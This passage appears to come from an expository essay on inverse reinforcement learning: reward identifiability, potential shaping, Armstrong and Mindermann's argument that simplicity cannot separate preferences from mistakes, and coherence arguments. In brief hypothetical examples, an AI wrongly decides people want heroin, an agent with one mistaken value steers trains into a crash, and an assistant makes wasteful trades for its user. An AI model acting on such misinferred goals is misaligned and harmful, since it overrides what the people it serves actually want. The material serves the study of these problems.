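R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy, P_a holds the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

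In the maze, three alternative actions in each of 10,000 cells give 30,000 inequalities for 10,000 unknown rewards. These inequalities always have many solutions. Doubling a solution or adding two solutions also gives a solution. A reward of 0 everywhere is always a solution, and it makes every policy optimal. An observer who looked for the simplest solution would pick this one and conclude that the agent has no preferences.

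Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions. It favors reward functions under which the agent's actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin. It also penalizes large rewards, which favors reward functions that are 0 in most states. The observer has to supply this preference for simple goals, since the inequalities don't include it.

### Changing every reward and no choice

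In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of reward changes that never affect what a rational agent does. The method, potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. It then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Over a whole path, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

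because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every path from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the best path is still the best. If a run can end, the state where it ends must have a potential of 0, a condition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include in their definition.

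A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, shows the effect. The robot can move left or right, but a move left from A hits a wall. The run ends at C. The original reward is 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The potentials, picked arbitrarily, are 5 for A and −3 for B.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays in A) | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
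| A, right (to B) | 0 | 0.9 × (−3) − 5 = −7.7 | −7.7 |
| B, left (to A) | 0 | 0.9 × 5 + 3 = 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B, right (to C) | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 |

All four rewards have changed, but the robot still moves right in both cells. The new rewards look like the goal of a robot trying to get away from C, because moving left from B gives 7.5 and entering C gives only 4. But if the robot moves left from B and then returns, it gets −7.7 for the trip back, and its total is 7.5 − 0.9 × 7.7 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.81, which is less than the 4 it gets by going straight to C. From A, it loses 5 in total if it stays forever and only 4.1 if it heads for C.

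### Agents that choose better actions more often

A perfectly rational agent shows which action is best but not by how much. Many IRL methods instead assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, with probabilities

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows the same policy, and λ sets how noisy its choices are. In the usual version, the agent also gets a bonus for varying its choices, which makes this noisy policy exactly optimal. Economists have long used the same model to describe an agent that always picks the best option but whose tastes vary randomly from moment to moment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two versions lead to identical behavior.

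Noise makes the agent more informative. If λ is 1 and a robot goes right 73% of the time and left 27% of the time, then going right is worth 1 more to it than going left. The observer can also rule out the zero reward, which would make the robot choose all its actions equally often. (This requires knowing λ, because strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise.)

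Even so, the observer can't recover the reward completely. As Kang states the theorem, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same noisy policy in a given environment if and only if some table of potentials Φ satisfies

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for every state and action, where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next state. This is potential shaping with the sign of Φ reversed. Kang credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for the economists' model in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, who proved it for reinforcement learning.

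The proof mostly consists of rearranging the formula for π. Let V(s) be the value of state s to the noisy agent. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Therefore

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer can measure π but not V. Cao and colleagues show that this formula turns any table of values V into a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. In the maze, the reward consists of 40,000 numbers, one for each cell and action. The policy supplies only 30,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, and this leaves 10,000 undetermined, one value of V for each cell.

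Behavior shows how attractive each action is to the agent, but not how much of that appeal is immediate and how much comes from what the action leads to. A robot that prefers to go right from A might like arriving in B, or it might like something it can do from there.

Economists usually close this gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, that action is replacement. The policy then determines all the other rewards. In the three-cell corridor, an observer who knew that moving left always has a reward of 0 could work out that both potentials are 0. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will also be wrong, even though it fits the behavior equally well.

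If we instead assume that rewards depend only on the state, one environment is enough to find a noisy agent's reward up to a constant, provided that the environment passes a test. Suppose each state has a score, and in every state all actions lead to the same average score. The environment passes if this is possible only when all the scores are equal. A loop-free maze passes, because any two cells that the robot can reach in one move from the same cell must have equal scores, and these equalities link the whole maze. So a noisy robot with patternless rewards of 0 to 3 would eventually reveal all 20,000 bits of its goal. A perfectly rational robot with the same rewards might reveal far less, because it might push against one wall forever.

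*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that the squared error in the estimated weights, counting only differences that affect behavior, is inversely proportional to the number of recorded trajectories. Each extra decimal digit of a weight therefore takes about 100 times as many trajectories, so an observer with a realistic amount of data will miss fine details of a complex goal.

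### Situations that never come up

These theorems mostly assume that the observer knows the whole policy, but recordings show the policy only in situations that occur. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two reward functions lead a noisy agent to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary changes in situations the agent cannot reach. If the maze contained a sealed room, the robot could have any preferences about the cells inside without changing its trajectories.

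A perfectly rational agent leaves much more unexplored because it never strays from its best routes. Skalse and colleagues show that its rewards elsewhere can vary greatly, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the route. Penalties off the route never make leaving worthwhile. If the robot gets out of the maze in 240 moves, it leaves more than 9,700 cells unvisited, and each could independently carry a penalty of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The robot's goal could therefore contain more than 19,000 bits of detail that its trajectory wouldn't reveal.

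### Watching the agent in several environments

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that until the mid-2010s, most IRL research inferred rewards from behavior in a single fixed environment. Amin and Singh asked what an observer could learn by changing the environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a cell y that it passes on the way. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new path shows that it also likes y. In another arrangement, with x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent settles for y.

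Amin and Singh then considered an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. Their method assumes a perfectly rational agent with rewards that depend only on the state, and it has two stages:

- The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Keeping the preferred state from each pair halves the candidates for the best state each time. A similar procedure finds the worst state.
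- In every other state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best state with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state lies between worst and best.

Each experiment tests all the states at once. For 10,000 cells, finding the best and worst cells takes about 14 experiments each, and about 7 more determine every other cell's reward to within 1% of the range between them. About 35 experiments would therefore reveal even a patternless reward over the whole maze to that precision, apart from its units and zero point, which never affect behavior. An agent that is indifferent to everything could still go undetected, because it can act like any other agent in every experiment.

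An experimenter who can only place walls can't create most of these environments. Amin and Singh also simulated this restricted case in a grid of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one cell by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the rewards.

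For noisy agents, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues assume that two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to actions. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the same reward, with its own unknown values V₁ or V₂. Setting the formulas equal gives

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

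A grid of 100 cells yields 400 such equations, one for each cell and action, with 200 unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how the agents behave. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reward is determined up to this constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1 for n states, which is 199 here. The paper confirms this on a simulated grid where moves went astray with probability 0.2 for one agent and 0.4 for the other.

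They also recovered the reward from two agents that acted on the same grid but had different discount factors. The more patient agent gives more weight to later rewards, so comparing the two shows how much of an action's value comes from those rewards. The environment must pass the same test as when rewards depend only on the state.

Some goals stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. An agent that enjoys sunshine gets the same extra reward from the weather whatever it does, so it acts exactly like an agent that doesn't care. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable that, like the weather here, evolves independently of everything else.

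Cao et al. and Rolland et al. also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. If the reward can depend on that too, potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing only the walls can't remove the ambiguity.

Such rewards can also be wrong when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each place has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for one and −998 for the other, so we can't tell from the agent's behavior which reward it has. If the odds change to 60:40, the averages become 1 and 200.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another, its average can take any value for actions whose consequences differ between the two.

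### Which gaps matter

An observer often doesn't need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer. If the purpose is to find the best policy in the same environment, potential shaping doesn't change the answer. Rolland and colleagues give a corresponding condition for predicting what an agent will do in a new environment. In a simulated grid with wind, they could not identify the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind distributions, they could predict behavior under others.

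When the remaining gaps do matter, the observer can plan for the worst case. Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and act as if it were correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead recommends the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. For example, suppose two rewards fit the data. One gives 10 points to plan X and 0 to plan Y, the other gives 0 to X and 10 to Y, and both give 8 to plan Z. Choosing Z loses 2 points whichever reward is correct, whereas trusting the wrong reward loses 10. The paper calls this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose at hand.

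Asking someone to compare behaviors can reveal more about their goal than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behavior and prefers the better one more reliably when the difference in reward is large. With unlimited comparisons, including comparisons of a single step with no step at all, the answers determine the reward of every possible move. If the person compares only complete runs from the starting point, the answers again leave most of the freedom to add potentials to the reward.

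### No upper limit on the goal's complexity

Behavior in one environment alone doesn't determine the complexity of a goal, by Skalse and colleagues' criterion, if rewards can depend on actions. Replacing the potential of 5 in the three-cell corridor with a number that has a million patternless decimal digits makes the reward function take more than 3 million bits to describe, but the robot still moves right in both cells. A longer patternless number would make the reward function even more complex, so even the simplest behavior is consistent with goals of unlimited complexity.

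There are also far more complex goals than simple ones. If each cell of the 100-by-100 maze other than the exit gets one of 256 potentials, there are nearly 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ shaped versions of the exit reward, and all produce the same arrows. Anyone who has a shaped version can subtract the exit reward and work out the potentials, so almost all the versions take close to 80,000 bits to describe. An observer who picked a version at random would almost certainly attribute a very complex goal to a robot that is just heading for the exit.

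By Lazzati and Metelli's measure, behavior is infinitely uninformative about how complex the agent's goal is. However many bits an observer guesses, there are rewards that fit the behavior and are more complex than the guess by arbitrarily many bits.

Behavior still sets a lower limit on the complexity of the agent's goal. For a known planner with a fixed rule for ties, this limit follows from the two-sided bound. A similar argument works for noisy agents if a program can compute their action probabilities to any precision. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that λ log π(a|s) is a reward function that produces the policy π, because every state then has a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to look ahead. This reward is about as complex as the policy. No reward that produces π can be much simpler, because a general planner can compute the policy from any such reward. Ties aren't a problem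 here, since each reward function has only one optimal noisy policy.

At best, behavior can therefore reveal the complexity of the simplest goal that would explain it. This is true even when behavior in several environments determines the reward up to a constant, because the constant could have a million digits. That complexity is easy to remove by rescaling every reward, as Amin and Singh do, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Any complexity that remains belongs to the agent's preferences. Preferences about things the agent can't influence are a more serious problem. An agent could have a ranking of millions of weather sequences that would take volumes to write down, and still behave in every environment like an agent that only wants to reach the exit.

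## If the agent may be irrational, does the simplest explanation recover its goal?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Nobody knows this about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. If we assume that the student is rational, we must conclude that they didn't mind missing it. A more natural explanation is that they wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, as people often do. Both explanations fit the behavior, but the second attributes the missed deadline to the student's planner instead of their goal.

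When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference called Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that it wouldn't pick out an irrational agent's real goal. They prove much of their argument, but the conclusion also depends on a conjecture.

### Any goal fits any behavior

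Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a planner p and a reward function R, with rewards between −1 and 1. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a deterministic policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in their setup knows the environment and the whole policy, so it can already predict everything the agent will do. It still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output a stored policy. For example, the maze robot that heads for the exit might have a reward function that penalizes reaching it and a planner that outputs the same policy regardless. Amin and Singh's method could uncover a rational agent's rewards with about 35 changes to the environment, but it fails without assumptions about the planner, because a planner can store a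 separate policy for every environment.

This is bad news for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best possible total. Whatever policy π the helper follows, some reward function R makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways, proves that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. The proof starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between the best total M and the worst total m. A policy that earns V has a regret of M − V. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the best total becomes −m and the same policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m.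 The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more. For example, if totals range from −10 to 10, a policy that earns 4 has a regret of 6 under one reward function and 14 under its opposite.

### Explanations that copy the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result still holds when simple hypotheses get more weight than complicated ones, although results of this kind often don't. They score each pair of planner p and reward R by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), and construct three degenerate decompositions, which copy the whole policy into either the planner or the reward. One uses the reward R_π, which rewards the agent for doing what the policy π does.

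| Pair | Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Always outputs π | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | It is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | It hates everything it does and always picks what it hates most |

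Another construction works on any pair of planner and reward, including the true one. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so every pair that explains the behavior has a partner with the opposite goal that explains it equally well. In the maze, the partner of "seeks the exit, which is worth 1" is "seeks the cell with the lowest reward, and the exit is worth −1". A helper that took the partner's reward, −R, to be what the robot wants would try to keep the robot away from the exit. The sign change therefore matters here, unlike when engineers describe a controller as minimizing a cost instead of maximizing a reward.

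All these pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. A short program can turn any compatible pair (p, R) into a degenerate one by applying p to R to get π, then building the new pair from π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, including the sign flip, adds more than c bits to the length of a pair. In such a language, the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are each at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, because a single conversion turns that pair into any of them. Flipping the signs twice restores the original pair, so K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

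Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Suppose also that the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" takes 100 bits, that turning a policy into the indifferent pair takes 200 and into the greedy pair 500, and that flipping the greedy pair's signs to get the anti-greedy pair takes another 50. Any compatible pair plus the 100-bit instruction is a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, the greedy pair 1,000,500 and the anti-greedy pair 1,000,550. All three are within 650 bits of the minimum, less than 0.07% of the total.

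We might hope that copying is wasteful when the agent really does pursue a simple goal. The maze robot's table of arrows has 20,000 bits, while the exit reward and the breadth-first search together have about 3,200. But a degenerate pair doesn't have to store the table. It can contain the shortest program for the table, which may be the search and the exit reward themselves. The indifferent pair then has the robot's real planner and goal inside it, relabeled as a habit, and costs only a few hundred bits more. (Vanessa Kosoy's measure avoids this problem by comparing a goal with the policies that achieve it equally well, rather than with other pairs.)

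### The step without a proof

Occam's razor can still favor the pair that people would endorse, even when the indifferent pair is close to the minimum length. The usual formalization gives an explanation of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the endorsed pair has the minimum 999,900 bits, it could outweigh the indifferent pair by as much as 2³⁰⁰ to 1. If it has 1,010,000 bits, the indifferent pair outweighs it by at least 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ to 1. A difference of about 1% in the endorsed pair's length is therefore enough to change which pair the razor favors. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the endorsed pair is considerably longer than the minimum.

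Regret makes it clearer what the conjecture requires. From the endorsed pair, a program can calculate both what a person does and how much they lose by it in every situation. The pair must therefore contain enough information for both:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(regret | π), apart from a small correction.

This does not apply to the degenerate pairs, because their regret is trivial. It is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the anti-greedy agent loses the same amount at every step. So the conjecture amounts to the claim that no short rule is enough to identify a person's mistakes from their complete behavior. The arguments for it are qualitative and vary in strength.

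One argument is that human biases are intricate. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, changed how much people would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account must give the exact size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. That would take many bits, but what people pay is behavior, so those bits are already in the policy. The endorsed pair adds only the judgment that the anchor's effect on the price is a mistake, and one general rule might cover every purchase.

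Arguing for the conjecture from the complexity of human values has the same weakness. Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, have argued that no short formula captures what people care about. They may well be right, but if complex values shape what people do, they also lengthen the description of the policy and of every degenerate pair built from it. Complex values put the endorsed pair at a disadvantage only to the extent that behavior doesn't reflect them.

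The argument from disagreement is better because it concerns information that the policy doesn't contain. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such findings that any split into planner and reward contains information about the culture and history of whoever made it.

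It is unclear how many bits this adds. Choosing one of 1,000 standards of rationality takes only 10 bits. The total would reach 10,000 bits if people had to make thousands of separate judgments with no common principle, but the cited studies show only that judgments differ, not how many of the differences are independent.

The remaining argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge isn't a proof, is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time and failed to find one. This is weak evidence, because short programs can be extremely hard to find. For example, astronomers tracked the planets for thousands of years before Newton found a law of gravity that fits on one line.

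Even without the conjecture, the razor can be unreliable. Suppose a maze has many loops, and the robot heads for the exit but takes a longer route in 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, scattered without pattern. Listing those cells takes about 4,700 bits. We can put the list in the planner, as places where the robot makes a mistake, or in the reward, as places where it gets a bonus that just outweighs the delay. Either way, the planner and reward together take about 7,900 bits, and any small difference depends on the programming language, so simplicity gives us no good reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

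So it is fairly safe to say that Occam's razor can't be trusted to separate preferences from mistakes, but much less certain that the simplest explanation of a real person would be a degenerate one.

### Why the wrong explanation matters

The same reasoning might seem to undermine Occam's razor in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, considers a theory in which tiny angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to worry about this theory, because its predictions are the same. But explanations of a person that give the same predictions can call for opposite kinds of help. A commenter on the post imagines an AI that decides people don't really want the coffee they drink every day. Another AI might decide that people really want heroin, since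 they would seek it out once they had tried it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

The contrast with physics is only partial, because physicists also want to know what would happen under other conditions, and they can't learn that from a bare list of events. But they can create some of those conditions and observe the result. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the policy already specifies what the agent does in every situation, so observing more behavior couldn't settle what the agent's goal is.

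A small error in the inferred goal can be as harmful as a large one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two railroad switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will aim for the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world is finite and people consider no state perfect, a mistake about a single state can lead the agent to outcomes whose value to people falls to the minimum as the agent becomes more powerful. The theorem shows that such mistakes exist, but not that they are likely. The railroad example also shows that values can be fragile without being complex, since four numbers describe everything people value in it.

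### Reviewers, languages and running time

NIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, published mixed reviews with the paper. One reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without experiments on humans. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture but doesn't affect the proof. Another noted that the regret result was not new and that the constant c had no stated upper limit. If c is large, "within c bits of the simplest" means little, because the number of pairs that short can grow exponentially with c. The draft's formal result also needed the assumption that a person's regret is complex even when the policy is known, and the same reviewer found no justification for it. The reviewer found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing and raised the score.

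Which pair is shortest also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a rigged language could make the endorsed pair far shorter than any other. Their definition of a reasonable language excludes such cases, but there is no generally accepted account of which languages are reasonable. If description lengths in ordinary languages differ by hundreds of bits, as Kolmogorov expected, changing the language could erase a gap of 300 bits but not one of 10,000. A language with short built-in words for "want" and "mistake" could favor the endorsed pair, but only because its designers had already decided what those words cover.

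A complexity measure that includes computation time might expose the degenerate pairs, depending on how it counts that time. The greedy planner tries every action, and the copying reward runs π each time, so in the maze π runs four times per move. Levin's Kt adds only 2 bits for this, but a measure that adds the full running time gives a much larger penalty.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither measure solves the problem. The indifferent planner runs π once, so it is about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner can be equally fast if it receives the reward's source code, because it can then detect that the reward merely copies a policy and run that policy directly. A degenerate pair can wrap whichever program for the behavior scores lowest on a measure, and its own score will be only slightly higher.

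Limiting the complexity of only one part of the pair doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. If we require the two parts to be similar in length, we can construct another degenerate pair by putting half of the policy in each.

### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and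 inferring the rest from data.

Knowing how an agent works inside could help an observer infer its goal. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. But the observer would still have to assume that the variable labeled "cards" represents the cards, and human brains have no such labels.

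Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, sketches how a few labeled examples might be enough for an algorithm to learn what people prefer. Programmers could tell it, for example, that a certain case of anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. If the algorithm generalized well, it could then learn from psychology papers and fiction what people mean by a preference. Without this information, it might treat everything people write about their preferences as more behavior to predict.

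Armstrong also describes a pessimistic scenario in which the examples don't generalize. The brain may use much of the same machinery for tastes and biases, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The algorithm would then separate biases from preferences incorrectly, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier given the wrong labels.

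### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's planner instead of assuming one. They simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with rewards in seven cells. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping, or tempted by nearby rewards. Each kind also had a noisy version, for 12 kinds in all. They inferred each agent's reward, planned optimally for the inferred reward, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

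| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume that it chooses better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the normative assumption that the agent is close to rational. Without this assumption, the method was the best at predicting behavior but recovered almost nothing about the rewards. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the version without the assumption predicted 72.4% of a rational agent's moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. The pattern was the same for biased agents. This combination of better prediction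 and almost no information about the goal is close to an experimental demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Learning the planner also made planning less accurate. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for a rational agent rose from under 90% to 98.1%. Although the exact calculation assumed rationality, it still scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for biased agents without noise. It scored below 9% for some with noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from approximate planning, at least with the networks of 2019.

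A newer method does much better by not modeling the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using examples in which they knew both. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent. It also learned from behavior that never achieved the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching toward the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

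The network could even infer the goal of an arm that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error followed a rule that the network could reverse. Labeled examples therefore remove the ambiguity between a goal and its opposite, but the method needs many of them. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states whose rewards were known. With 80 tasks and 100 states each, the robot made almost no progress on the carrying task when the demonstrations were very poor. The training examples must also come from the same kind of agent as the one whose goal is being inferred. Experimenters can get labeled examples from people by giving them a task with a known goal, but nobody knows the correct labels for what people want from life.

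### Assuming a particular kind of irrationality

Other researchers assume a specific model of human error and estimate its details. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, and looks for the attentional biases that make their recorded actions most probable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to the human ratings used to train language models. It varies the assumed rationality from one response to the next, giving less weight to judgments that a bias probably affected.

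These methods depend on accurate models of behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In typical cases, though, more accurate models of people usually lead to more accurate rewards, as experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game suggest in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). Even a model that fits perfectly can be wrong because, according to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user in one environment can be indistinguishable from an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

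If the observer does know the bias, irrationality can make the agent's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away, whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't reveal its preference. An overly optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

How much the observer can learn also depends on the kind of imperfection. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss shrinks toward zero, it can learn from the agent's choices which action is best, but not by how much. If the agent instead settles into choosing better actions more often, in the proportions given by the noisy model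 used in IRL, the observer can gradually work out the rewards, apart from a constant, from how often the agent chooses each action.

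## When is a goal the shortest description of what an agent does?

Every policy maximizes the copying reward, which rewards an agent for doing what it already does, so even a stone maximizes some utility function. But a goal that only restates behavior doesn't help predict it. Some researchers therefore count a goal as real only if it describes the behavior more briefly than other explanations do. This idea grew partly out of a dispute about what rationality implies for advanced AI systems.

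### A robot that only twitches

Decision theorists have proved several coherence theorems. Roughly, if an agent's preferences obey a few consistency rules, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks the rules can lose money and gain nothing. If it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, it will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the fruit it started with. Some people concerned about AI inferred that highly capable systems would become coherent and therefore pursue goals relentlessly.

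In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that the last step doesn't follow. A robot that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a copying reward that scores whole histories, so it breaks no rule of coherence. But it has no goal in the ordinary sense and threatens nobody.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) and *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts) both accept that coherence rules out no behavior. But Grace argues that coherence can still make some behavior more likely, which is what matters for a forecast.

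Her other reply is that an agent can have an internal reason to change, even though an observer can always find a utility function that its behavior maximizes. Suppose a digital assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The assistant might simply like agreeing to offers. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace compares these two possibilities to two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We'd expect the second car to drive off eventually.

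Grace expects this kind of reform to leave agents close to where they started. An agent that hasn't settled on a value for a red ball, somewhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, will probably settle on about 12 rather than come to value some peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its aims more forcefully. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

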